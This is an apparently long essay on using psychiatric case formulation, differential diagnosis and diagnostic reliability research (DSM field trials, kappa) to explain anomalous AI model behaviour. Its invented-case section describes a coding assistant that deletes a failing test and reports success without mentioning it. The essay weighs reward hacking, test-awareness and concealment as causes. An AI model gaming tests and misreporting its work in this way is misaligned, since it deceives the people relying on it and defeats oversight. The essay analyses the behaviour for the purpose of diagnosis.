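# Clinical case formulation and differential diagnosis as methods for explaining anomalous AI model behaviour

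## What is a case formulation, and what would it explain about an AI model?

A case formulation is a written hypothesis about what started the problem in one case, what keeps it going and what should change it. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists write formulations about their patients, usually alongside a diagnosis, which names the disorder. They reach the diagnosis through differential diagnosis, a method used throughout medicine, in which they list the conditions that could produce the same signs and look for evidence that tells them apart.

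AI models sometimes do things that their developers did not intend and cannot readily explain, and several researchers have proposed that investigators borrow case formulation and differential diagnosis from clinical practice. Jeong (2026) argues in *Model Medicine* that an engineer with a misbehaving model is in much the same position as a physician, who cannot see a patient's liver and has to work from outward signs, the patient's own report and tests. The physician compares the results with known conditions, tries a treatment and watches the response. Jeong adds that medicine has had centuries to develop ways of working under this limitation. The argument assumes that the clinical methods work and would also work on computer programs, but it does not require models to be alive or conscious.

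### Description, diagnosis and formulation

A clinician first describes what the patient does, feels and reports, how long this has lasted, and what it disrupts. The clinician then assigns the case to a category in a nosology, which is a classification of disorders with rules for assigning cases. The best known in psychiatry is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. For each disorder, the DSM lists which symptoms the patient must have, how long they must last, and which other conditions the clinician must exclude. A case formulation goes further and explains how the problem arose in this particular patient.

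A diagnosis can be correct and still explain little. *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?* (Macneil, Hasty and colleagues, 2012) notes that patients need only some of the symptoms on a list to meet the criteria, so two people with the same diagnosis can share few symptoms, and in some cases none. The DSM's definition of a mental disorder does refer to causes, because it requires the visible disturbance to reflect an underlying dysfunction. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019), accounts that explain disorders by inner causes regularly rely on processes that nobody has yet found. Psychiatrists also disagree about the labels themselves, sometimes badly.

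A formulation addresses what a diagnostic label leaves open, which Macneil and colleagues put as three classic questions: why this person, why this problem, and why now? Formulations also leave more room for disagreement than diagnoses do. According to a London training handbook quoted in Owen (2023), *What is formulation in psychiatry?*, two experts who assess the same patient may write similar summaries but different formulations. The handbook uses this to show how demanding formulation is, but it is also a reason for caution, because if the two formulations contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

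Diagnosis is still necessary. Owen takes from the psychiatrist Paul McHugh the idea that a clinician must know what kind of thing needs explaining before looking for its cause. For example, a doctor can recognise delirium without knowing what caused it, and then knows where to look for the cause.

### Differential diagnosis, step by step

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) gives a standard account of diagnosis. The clinician gathers information through an interview, an examination and tests, then lists conditions that could explain it. For each condition, the clinician works out what else they would expect to find if the patient had it. Diabetes, for instance, should produce a blood sugar level above 126 mg/dl after an eight-hour fast. The clinician checks for these findings, raises or lowers the probability of each condition, and gathers more information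 where two conditions remain close in probability. When one condition leads, the clinician checks whether it accounts for all the signs, whether it fits what else is known about the patient, and whether a single diagnosis is enough.

The arithmetic behind the re-weighting is Bayes' theorem. For two rival conditions A and B, it can take this form:

odds of A over B after a finding = odds before × (how often A produces the finding ÷ how often B produces it)

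If both conditions produce a finding equally often, the finding doesn't change the odds between them, however striking it looks. The "odds before" matter just as much. Suppose that 10 people in every 10,000 have a disease, and that a test detects nine of those ten but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 500 healthy people will test positive alongside the nine sick ones, so someone who tests positive still has less than a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. Clinicians who forget this diagnose rare diseases too often.

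Treatment can also test a diagnosis, though poorly. The National Academies caution that a patient may not respond to the right treatment, or may improve for unrelated reasons.

Psychiatry has its own version. The *DSM-5 Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, from the American Psychiatric Association, sets out six steps:

1. Rule out malingering and factitious disorder, in which the patient feigns symptoms.
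2. Rule out drugs and medication as the cause.
3. Rule out a general medical condition.
4. Determine the specific primary disorder.
5. For problems that fit no specific disorder, separate a maladaptive response to a stressful event from the residual categories.
6. Establish the boundary with no mental disorder at all.

Michael First, who wrote the handbook, explained the order of the steps in a 2014 talk, covered in HMP Global Learning Network's *Six Steps to Better DSM-5 Differential Diagnosis*. The clinician starts by considering whether the patient is being honest, because a diagnosis based on reported symptoms is worthless if the reports are false, although First warned against treating every patient as a hostile witness. The clinician considers drugs early because they can cause virtually any psychiatric presentation. Thyroid problems can also cause depression, so the clinician looks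 for an outside or physical cause before diagnosing a primary mental disorder.

### The Five Ps

Once clinicians have a working diagnosis, they need a way to write down the explanation. A popular layout is the Five Ps: presenting problem, then predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective factors. Owen uses a version that counts only the last four and illustrates it with a 40-year-old asylum seeker in London who has had a low mood for six months. He sleeps badly, has lost weight, cannot concentrate and drinks vodka every day. He says he was tortured for his political activity. He has been unable to work since he arrived a year ago, and friends support him.

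The presenting problem is what the patient and clinician agree is going wrong, which here includes the low mood and the lack of work. Predisposing factors, which could include the torture, made the person vulnerable beforehand. Precipitating factors come shortly before the onset. The case description contains no obvious one, so the psychiatrist would want to ask what happened in the six months between the man's arrival a year ago and the fall in his mood. Perpetuating factors keep the problem going, as the vodka and the poor sleep may do. Protective factors, such as the friends, limit the damage. Treatment then targets the factors a clinician can change, which include the drinking but not the torture.

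Such a form is easy to fill in with plausible guesses. Owen therefore requires every entry to be backed by research showing that the factor can cause this kind of problem and that the proposed treatment modifies it. But the research describes groups and the formulation is about one person, so Owen also suggests checking that the factor is present in this patient, preferring factors with large effects, and looking for signs that the complaint rises and falls with the factor. A British textbook that Owen cites calls formulation "too muddled for the examination room", and Macneil and colleagues, who favour it, concede that doubts remain about how far clinicians agree with one another's formulations.

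### Functional analysis: what comes before and what comes after

Behavioural psychologists have a narrower method, functional analysis, which is easier to test. As Aguirre-Camacho and Palomino (2025) describe it in *Functional Analysis in Clinical Settings*, the clinician looks at the antecedent (what precedes the behaviour), the behaviour itself and its consequence (what follows). A consequence that makes the behaviour more likely in future is a reinforcer, whether or not it is pleasant.

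A complete analysis includes one hypothesis about how the behaviour began and another about what maintains it, and the two often differ. For example, a passenger might cancel a trip after a rough landing, then keep avoiding flights because each cancellation brings relief, which makes the next one more likely. A therapist who dealt only with the memory of the landing could leave the avoidance in place.

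An event that precedes or follows a behaviour may not be its cause, so clinicians experiment where they can. Carr and colleagues compared a child's self-injury after demands, such as "Point to the window", with self-injury after remarks, such as "The birds are singing". The review *Understanding Challenging Behaviors in Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that self-injury rose dramatically after the demands and only slightly after the remarks. This suggests that the child was trying to escape the demands. Therapists now test escape and other possible functions of a behaviour in turn. *Assessment and Treatment of Target Behavior Maintained by Social Avoidance* describes sessions of five or ten minutes in which the therapist withholds one candidate reinforcer, such as attention, a favourite object or a break from a task, and provides it briefly each time the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour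 is frequent in the attention condition and rare in the others, attention probably maintains it.

Aguirre-Camacho and Palomino acknowledge that clinicians in ordinary practice seldom have this much control and rely heavily on what patients remember and choose to report. The experiment is much easier with an AI model, because an investigator can run the same episode hundreds of times and change one feature of the prompt or environment. Researchers call this a counterfactual test.

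### The parts of a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's behaviour. One common kind uses human feedback, where people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. Another kind rewards results that a computer can check, such as whether software passes its tests.

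The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the text it processes, called the context, varies. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the company operating the model. Many models also write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. As the model processes all this text, it computes numbers called activations, which researchers can record and study.

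A model by itself only returns text. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that engineers make it an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software that carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file or running a command. The software adds the results to the context and queries the model again, until the model replies without requesting an action. The cause of an odd action can therefore lie in the weights, the context or the surrounding software. Jeong reports an agent whose file of rules for its own conduct changed 14 times in 30 days. The agent made 12 of those changes itself, while its weights stayed the same.

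This arrangement also limits the analogy with functional analysis. The air passenger learns from each cancelled trip, but a model with fixed weights does not learn from one session to the next unless it keeps notes or its developers use records of the sessions in later training. The reinforcement that shaped a habit usually happened during training, and an investigator who looks only at what followed the behaviour today will miss it.

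### An invented case: the deleted test

An AI model's behaviour is anomalous when it departs from what its developers intended or expected and has no agreed explanation. The definition doesn't require an inner disorder, because the cause may be a badly worded request, in which case the model needs no repair.

In an invented case, a programmer asks a coding assistant to get a program ready for release and to "clean up anything out of date". One automated test, which checks how the program rounds prices, keeps failing. The assistant tries three repairs, but none works. It then writes "this test looks outdated" in its chain of thought. It deletes the test, runs the remaining ones and reports that all tests pass, without mentioning the deletion.

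At least four explanations fit the assistant's deletion of the test. The assistant may have misread the instruction, so that "anything out of date" seemed to cover the test. It may have a habit that training rewarded. It may have processed the task as a simulation in which nothing real was at stake. Or it may have represented the deletion as something the programmer would object to, and left it out of the report for that reason. All four would produce the deletion, so the deletion does little to distinguish them, and an investigator has to ask what else each one predicts.

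| Explanation | What a rerun should show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Deletions stop once the request says that every test must stay | Reword the request or the system prompt |
| Habit rewarded in training | Deletions continue in some runs despite clear wording, and turn up in unrelated projects | Change the training tasks so that deletion earns nothing, then fine-tune again |
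| Belief that it is in a simulation | Deletions become rarer when the project looks like a real company's | Train the model to treat every task as real, and distrust earlier results from artificial tests |
| Deliberate concealment | The report is less candid when the context suggests that nobody will check the files | Remove the permission to delete, have someone else check all changes, and keep the model off sensitive work |

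Before any rerun, the investigator can judge how likely each candidate explanation is from what is already known about such systems. Gui lists deleting tests among the known ways to earn a reward without doing the task, and explains that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, honest or not. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the same weakness: a check on the final result can confirm that the software passes, but cannot show whether the agent did legitimate work. In *SpecBench* (2026), some coding agents stored the contents of the tests in a lookup table instead of writing a working program. So the habit starts with a fairly high probability. The simulation hypothesis is also plausible. The press release for the *International AI Safety Report*, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that some models can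 now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. But these are facts about models in general, so Owen's difficulty applies again. Knowing that training often produces this habit does not settle what happened in this session.

The clues from the session itself are weak. The line about an outdated test favours a misreading, unless it was a pretext. The report's failure to mention the deletion favours concealment, though short reports leave out a lot. Two explanations may also both be true, since the model may have deleted the test out of a trained habit and then left this out of the report to conceal it. This is why the last step in a differential diagnosis is to check whether one diagnosis is enough.

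Suppose that the reruns point to the habit. The Five Ps might then read:

- Presenting problem: the assistant deletes a failing test and reports success without mentioning it.
- Predisposing factors: training tasks that rewarded a passing set of tests and did not check whether any had gone.
- Precipitating factors: three failed repairs, and an instruction loose enough to permit the deletion.
- Perpetuating factors: the same training tasks are still in use for the next version, and the release software does not count a missing test as a failure.
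- Protective factors: the project keeps old versions of every file, so the programmer can restore the test, and a colleague reviews changes before release.

A mistake about the cause could lead developers to choose the wrong remedy. If they wrongly blame the wording and rewrite the system prompt, the deletions may well become rarer, and the developers may conclude that they were right. The habit would still be in the weights and could reappear in a situation that the new wording does not cover. Jeong compares a change of prompt to a non-invasive treatment and full fine-tuning to chemotherapy. The comparison conveys the difference in what the two can disturb, but Jeong describes this scheme of treatments as entirely theoretical. A mistake would be more serious if the model conceals its deletions, because further training that merely penalised visible ones could leave a model that hides them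 better.

An investigator wrongly convinced that the model was concealing something could have filled in the same five headings just as neatly, with the silent report as the presenting problem and the lack of supervision as a perpetuating factor. A complete formulation is therefore no evidence that the formulation is true. Any value in the clinical structure must come from making investigators write down rival explanations, work out what each predicts, and look for the finding that would count against the one they favour. Good investigators may already do all of this, so the question is whether they find the right cause more often with the structure than without it.

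## How often do psychiatrists agree on a diagnosis?

Two psychiatrists who interview the same patient separately will usually agree about dementia or post-traumatic stress disorder, but will often disagree about depression. Researchers call this reliability, the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor at different times, reach the same conclusion. Psychiatrists have measured it for more than half a century, and their results suggest how consistent investigators of AI models would be if they adopted a similar method.

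### Measuring agreement with kappa

Counting how often two clinicians agree is not enough, because two clinicians who guessed would also agree some of the time. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means that the raters did no better than chance.

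Suppose that two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients, and that each of them diagnoses depression in 20.

| | B diagnoses depression | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnoses depression | 10 | 10 |
| A does not | 10 | 70 |

Suppose psychiatrists A and B each diagnose a disorder in 20 of the same 100 patients, but only 10 patients receive the diagnosis from both. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 whom neither diagnosed, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had assigned 20 diagnoses at random, both would be expected to diagnose 4 per cent of the patients (0.2 × 0.2) and neither would diagnose 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The 80 per cent figure looks much better because it includes the 70 patients whom neither diagnosed, although B confirmed only half of A's diagnoses.

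Kappa also depends on how common the diagnosis is. If each psychiatrist diagnosed 50 of the 100 patients, and they agreed that 40 patients had the disorder and 40 did not, observed agreement would again be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. It therefore helps to convert kappa into the probability that one rater confirms the other's diagnosis. When both raters make the diagnosis in a proportion *p* of patients, this probability is *p* + kappa × (1 − *p*). In the example with 20 diagnoses each, it is 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8, or 0.5.

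### From the US–UK project to DSM-III

Around 1970, the US–UK Diagnostic Project compared psychiatrists in the two countries, partly by showing them videotaped interviews. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* that the project's main finding was that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose affective disorders, such as depression and mania. Differences between the two countries' patients could not explain the gap where both groups watched the same tapes.

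In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss re-analysed earlier reliability studies using kappa. They considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, and the main diagnoses fell well short, with 0.57 for schizophrenia and 0.41 for affective disorders. According to Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, the early researchers had been unsure how to interpret their results. Spitzer used kappa to argue that psychiatry had a reliability problem and that he knew how to fix it.

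His remedy was to write down explicit criteria for each disorder. Spitzer led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the DSM, which introduced the kind of symptom lists that psychiatrists still use. Results from research criteria had been mixed before then. Helzer and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.82 for mania in 1977, but only 0.55 for depression. The DSM-III field trials, in which clinicians tried out the new criteria on patients, then produced an overall kappa of 0.72. Boberg and colleagues set these results beside those from the trials of DSM-5, the 2013 edition:

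| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41 (all affective disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all affective disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | included above | 0.55 | included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety disorder) |

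The trials differed too much for the table's drop in agreement after 1980 to show that diagnosis became less reliable. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), who ran the DSM-5 trials, point out in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* that many diagnoses in the DSM-III trials had fewer than six patients. The DSM-III researchers merged these into broad groups, which makes agreement easier, since two clinicians who disagree about the type of anxiety disorder can still agree that the patient has one. For a third of the patients, both clinicians also rated the same interview. DSM-III had a strict hierarchy, under which a diagnosis such as schizophrenia displaced lower ones such as panic disorder, so clinicians had fewer labels to disagree about.

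### The DSM-5 field trials

In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, Regier and colleagues studied how well clinicians agree in ordinary practice. They recruited patients at eleven academic centres in the two countries and did not exclude people with several disorders or an unclear presentation. They randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who did not know of any earlier diagnosis. Each clinician interviewed the patient in the usual way and then filled in a computerised symptom checklist. The two interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart.

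Enough patients took part to give a reasonably precise kappa for 23 diagnoses. These are some of the results, pooled where more than one centre studied the disorder:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (includes dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
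| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

Clinicians at the Houston centre diagnosed PTSD in 42 per cent of patients, after weighting, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.69. By the conversion above, when one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other had about an 82 per cent chance of doing so too. For major depression, with a prevalence of 36 per cent and a kappa of 0.25, the chance was about 52 per cent.

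The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain its poor result. Regier and colleagues attribute the result to comorbidity, where one patient meets the criteria for several disorders at once. For example, a veteran may have nightmares, drink heavily, worry constantly and have lost interest in life. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, alcohol use disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression, while another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms. Both record PTSD, so its kappa stays high, but they differ on the other three disorders even if they noticed the same symptoms. Comorbidity probably accounts for some of the disagreement, though the trials did not measure how much.

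Agreement also varied between centres. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA. A single kappa for a diagnosis does not show these differences. The result depends on which patients attend a clinic and who examines them, as well as on the wording in the manual.

### One recording or two interviews

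Many earlier studies made agreement easier by having one clinician interview the patient and a second rate a recording. Both clinicians judged the same answers, so they could disagree only about what those answers meant. In separate interviews, one clinician may ask about a symptom that the other forgets, and the patient may tell them different things. Psychiatric Times' *Inter-Rater Reliability in Psychiatric Diagnosis* lists sources of such disagreement, including interviewing skill, use of time, and access to information from relatives or records.

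Chmielewski and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of measuring diagnostic agreement in *Method Matters*. Interviewers used a standard set of questions to diagnose psychiatric patients under the criteria of DSM-IV, the edition before DSM-5. The average kappa was 0.80 when a second rater listened to an audio recording of the interview, but 0.47 when a different interviewer saw the patient a week later. The symptoms patients reported on questionnaires were highly stable over that week, and changes in those reports did not track changes in diagnosis. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the interviews rather than from changes in the patients.

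Agreement can be higher than this when clinicians use a standard interview. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* summarises tests of the SCID-5, a widely used semi-structured interview based on DSM-5. Separate interviews gave kappas of at least 0.75 for several diagnoses, including major depression. But few clinicians have time for such an interview with every patient, and the DSM-5 trials deliberately tested clinicians' usual practice.

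The World Health Organization's manual, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), has had similar trials. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed and colleagues, 2018) tested the eleventh edition with 1,806 patients and 339 clinicians in 13 countries. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. These are higher than most of the DSM-5 figures, but the two clinicians assessing each patient relied on the same clinical information. The study therefore shows how consistently clinicians apply the ICD-11 guidelines to the same information, but not whether a patient would get the same diagnosis at another hospital.

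Doctors can disagree on a diagnosis even when they have the same facts. Boberg and colleagues sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. Two doctors who judged the same case agreed about 55 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can be used when many raters each see only some of the cases, was 0.48. Psychiatrists did not agree with one another significantly more than trainees did, and years of experience made no significant difference.

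The doctors' disagreements followed a pattern rather than arising from guesswork. In one case written to depict schizophrenia, 41 per cent diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and 37 per cent schizophrenia, yet 92 per cent recognised OCD in a typical case. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors focused on the obvious obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to psychotic ones, which take precedence under ICD-10, the edition in use.

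Routine practice can probably achieve better agreement than a kappa of 0.48. Boberg and colleagues think this figure may be close to the limit, since every doctor had clear and sufficient information, but they did not tell the doctors to work through the ICD-10 criteria. Clinicians in the ICD-11 study applied written guidelines and reached kappas as high or higher for nearly every disorder. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that clinicians need the same facts and must deliberately apply the same rules to them.

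The choice of method would matter just as much for AI models. Two investigators who label the same transcript are like two raters who share a recording. It would be a harder test if each investigator had access to the model and chose their own questions and experiments.

### Agreement without truth

Even perfect agreement would not show that a diagnosis is right. Validity is how far a category matches something real, such as a shared cause or response to treatment. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever. Two nurses with good thermometers will agree almost perfectly about who has a fever, but the patients may have malaria, influenza or an infected wound. A doctor who treated fever as one disease would give many of them the wrong drug.

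Reliability is still necessary. If clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, each study of it will include a different mixture of patients and is unlikely to find a common cause. This is why the journal editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* calls reliability "the first test of validity". Later tests examine whether patients with the diagnosis have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment, have relatives with the same disorder, share laboratory findings, and differ from patients with other diagnoses.

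Many psychiatric diagnoses are hard to separate from one another. At Houston, Regier and colleagues found that only a minority of patients had major depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety disorder on its own. At least one clinician diagnosed PTSD in 37 of the 39 patients who were enrolled as likely cases of mild traumatic brain injury and completed both interviews. Some of these patients may have had two conditions, or one condition may have led to the other. But the manual's criteria may also split one problem into two, or include the same symptom under both diagnoses. Poor sleep, for instance, appears in the criteria for depression, PTSD and generalised anxiety disorder.

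Two people diagnosed with major depression may have little in common. The DSM requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, which allows 227 combinations. Two patients with five symptoms each may share only one, and if it is disturbed sleep, one of them may sleep too little and the other too much. The cut-off of five has no deep justification. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), quotes Spitzer's explanation that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". Aftab contrasts this with high blood pressure, where doctors choose the threshold to reduce the risk of heart disease.

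Once a label is in use, people can easily reify it, which means treating it as a thing and then as a cause. For example, a doctor might say that a man has lost interest in his work because he has depression. This explanation is circular, because his loss of interest was part of the evidence for the diagnosis. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) recommends thinking of most psychiatric diagnoses as open concepts, which have fuzzy boundaries, a list of signs that researchers can keep extending, and an inner nature that nobody yet understands. On this view, the DSM criteria are a fallible guide to schizophrenia and do not define it.

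A label that doesn't name a cause can still be useful if it helps clinicians predict how the illness will develop or which treatment will help. If an investigator called the coding assistant's deletion of a failing test "test-deletion syndrome", citing that syndrome as the reason for the deletion would explain nothing. But the name would be useful if assistants that fit it also behaved alike in other situations, or improved after the same change in training.

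### Is psychiatry worse than the rest of medicine?

Defenders of the DSM-5 results argue that critics expect too much. Regier and colleagues predicted that their kappas would be lower than those from studies with selected patients and highly trained interviewers, and closer to those for other medical diagnoses in ordinary clinics. They called 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", so 14 of the 23 diagnoses rated good or better. David Kupfer, who chaired the work on DSM-5, told Psychiatric News (2012) that the results showed clinicians were comfortable with the new criteria.

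Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott had already objected to such standards in a 2012 letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*. They noted that in one of the medical studies offered for comparison, on children's skin lesions, the researchers had themselves called kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Boberg and colleagues also think that the apparent progress since the 1970s comes more from changed labels than from changed results. Of the 23 diagnoses, only major neurocognitive disorder would meet the threshold of 0.7 that Spitzer and Fleiss used in 1974.

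The defenders are right that a kappa near 1 is unrealistic for a single interview in a busy clinic. But the comparison with medicine is limited, because dermatologists who disagree about a lesion can often send a sample to a laboratory, whereas psychiatrists who disagree about depression usually have no such test. Regier and colleagues acknowledge that one assessment may not be enough for diagnoses with a kappa below 0.60. Further interviews, or information from relatives, may reveal something the first clinician missed.

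### Replacing the categories

Other researchers accept that the categories are poor and want to replace them. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) uses statistics on which symptoms tend to occur together to build a set of scales, and places each person on those scales. One broad scale, called internalising, includes narrower ones for distress and fear.

Scales should improve agreement between clinicians. If one clinician counts four symptoms of depression and another counts five, they differ by one point on a scale, but under the DSM only the second diagnoses depression. Aftab reports that HiTOP's broad scales give more stable results than DSM categories and relate more strongly to outside evidence. However, a doctor must still decide whether to prescribe a drug, so someone has to choose a cut-off. HiTOP also starts from symptoms, and knowing that two symptoms occur together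 doesn't show what causes them.

The Research Domain Criteria, a programme of the US National Institute of Mental Health, aims more directly at causes. Its researchers look for biological and behavioural measures that correlate, whatever the patient's diagnosis. A committee planning the next DSM has reviewed some of the biological evidence, and Aftab summarises its findings. For example, about 27 per cent of patients with depression have raised levels of a blood marker of inflammation, and these patients respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the usual first choice. If that result is confirmed, it would be a better reason to divide depression into subtypes than any count of symptoms.

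But the committee found that, apart from recent tests for Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. Genetic scores, for example, predict schizophrenia too weakly to diagnose it. People in the top tenth for genetic risk have 2.3 times higher odds of the diagnosis, but if the disorder affects one person in a hundred, about 98 in a hundred of these high scorers will still not have it.

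### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association published the committee's proposals in January 2026. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), the association's announcement, describes a proposed assessment with four parts: the patient's circumstances and daily functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The committee also suggested the name *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, which Psychiatric News presented as settled by May in *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026). The manual would become an online document that the association could update in smaller steps, though WBHM reported in January, in *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, that there was no strict timetable.

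The committee concedes much of the critics' case. In Aftab's account, it accepts that DSM diagnoses are not natural kinds, which are categories that exist whether or not anyone names them, such as chemical elements. It also says that only a minority of patients have the classic form of a single disorder. Under its plan, a clinician with little information could record a broad category such as psychosis and leave the specific diagnosis open. This would probably raise agreement, since Boberg and colleagues also found higher agreement for broader categories, but a broad label gives less guidance on treatment.

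Critics doubt that the plan goes far enough. An article in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that the committee has largely overlooked the central question of whether the diagnoses are real, and that adding biological and social information will not answer it. Aftab is more favourable, but objects that the manual presents all diagnoses as equally well supported, although some have far more evidence than others. He proposes that each entry summarise how well clinicians agree on the diagnosis, how stable it is over time and what it predicts.

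## Does case formulation do better than a diagnostic label?

Many clinicians accept these criticisms of diagnosis and think a case formulation guides treatment better, because it can combine several causes and predicts what should change if the therapist addresses one of them. Researchers have tested whether clinicians who formulate the same case agree on the explanation, and whether patients do better when therapists tailor treatment to each patient. The evidence on both points is weaker than formulation's popularity would suggest.

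### The argument for formulation

A strategy that works on average can fail or harm particular people. *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* (Li, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that followed how individuals coped over time. One common strategy, which psychologists consider effective for people in general, was to repeat what had worked in the past. Of the participants, 27 per cent benefited from it, but 14 per cent had worse mental health when they used it.

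A label can also hide differences in what keeps a problem going. *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* (2019), which favours formulation, cites Carr and Durand's finding that the right treatment for disruptive behaviour depended on whether the behaviour served to escape something or to get attention. For example, sending a disruptive child out of the classroom may discourage one who wants attention, but will reward one who wants to avoid the lesson.

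The psychologist Daniel Freeman's account of persecutory delusions shows how a formulation can combine causes. *Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis* (Spencer, 2024) lists six processes that, in this account, can keep such a delusion going: worry, low self-confidence, unusual experiences such as hearing voices, poor sleep, hasty reasoning, and precautions such as staying indoors. The precautions matter because the patient credits them for the absence of harm and so never learns that the threat was unreal. Trials that targeted these processes one at a time reduced paranoia, which is much stronger support than most formulations have. A therapist must still find out which of the six apply to a given patient.

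### Agreement on the problem and on its cause

*How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) reviewed 18 studies in which clinicians formulated the same cases or rated formulations of them. Most of the studies used the intraclass correlation, which works much like kappa but suits ratings on a scale. Agreement ranged from almost none to nearly perfect, often within a single study.

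Much of this variation depends on what the clinicians had to agree about. In 1995 Persons, Mooney and Padesky gave recorded material from two clients, one with depression and one with anxiety, to 46 participants, nearly all of them qualified. The participants listed each client's problems and then rated, from 0 to 10, how relevant various underlying beliefs were to the case. Agreement on the problems ranged from 13 to 98 per cent for one client and from 67 to 100 per cent for the other. For the underlying beliefs, the intraclass correlation for a single clinician ranged from 0.07 to 0.70, and Spencer gives the average as 0.46. Persons and Bertagnolli repeated the study in 1999 and told participants which situations to consider when rating the beliefs, but this did not improve agreement.

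Kuyken, Fothergill and colleagues (2005), in *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation*, used a larger group and a stricter format. They gave 115 therapists a video and assessment results for one case and asked them to fill in a standard diagram designed by the psychologist Judith Beck, with Beck's own version as the benchmark. The therapists agreed well with her and with one another about the client's current problems, moderately about ways of coping, and poorly about the hidden assumptions behind them, such as "if I am not perfect, people will reject me". Agreement with the benchmark ranged from 7 to 73 per cent, depending on the part of the diagram. The researchers judged only 44 per cent of the formulations to be at least good enough.

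Dudley and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2010 study in which a psychologist played a client with psychosis. Agreement was about 92 per cent on visible behaviour and much lower on the client's core beliefs. This is expected, since a clinician can see or hear about behaviour but has to infer beliefs using a theory.

Describing a case can cause trouble too, because people who read the same facts may differ over which of them is the problem. In a 1983 study by Wilson and Evans, participants read about three fictional children, and agreement on the children's problems was only 30 to 43 per cent. In the invented case of the coding assistant, two investigators could agree that it deleted a test and wrote an incomplete report, but disagree about which action more needs explaining.

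### Do averaging, training or a fixed format help?

Some of the highest figures in this research come from averaging the ratings of several clinicians. When their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

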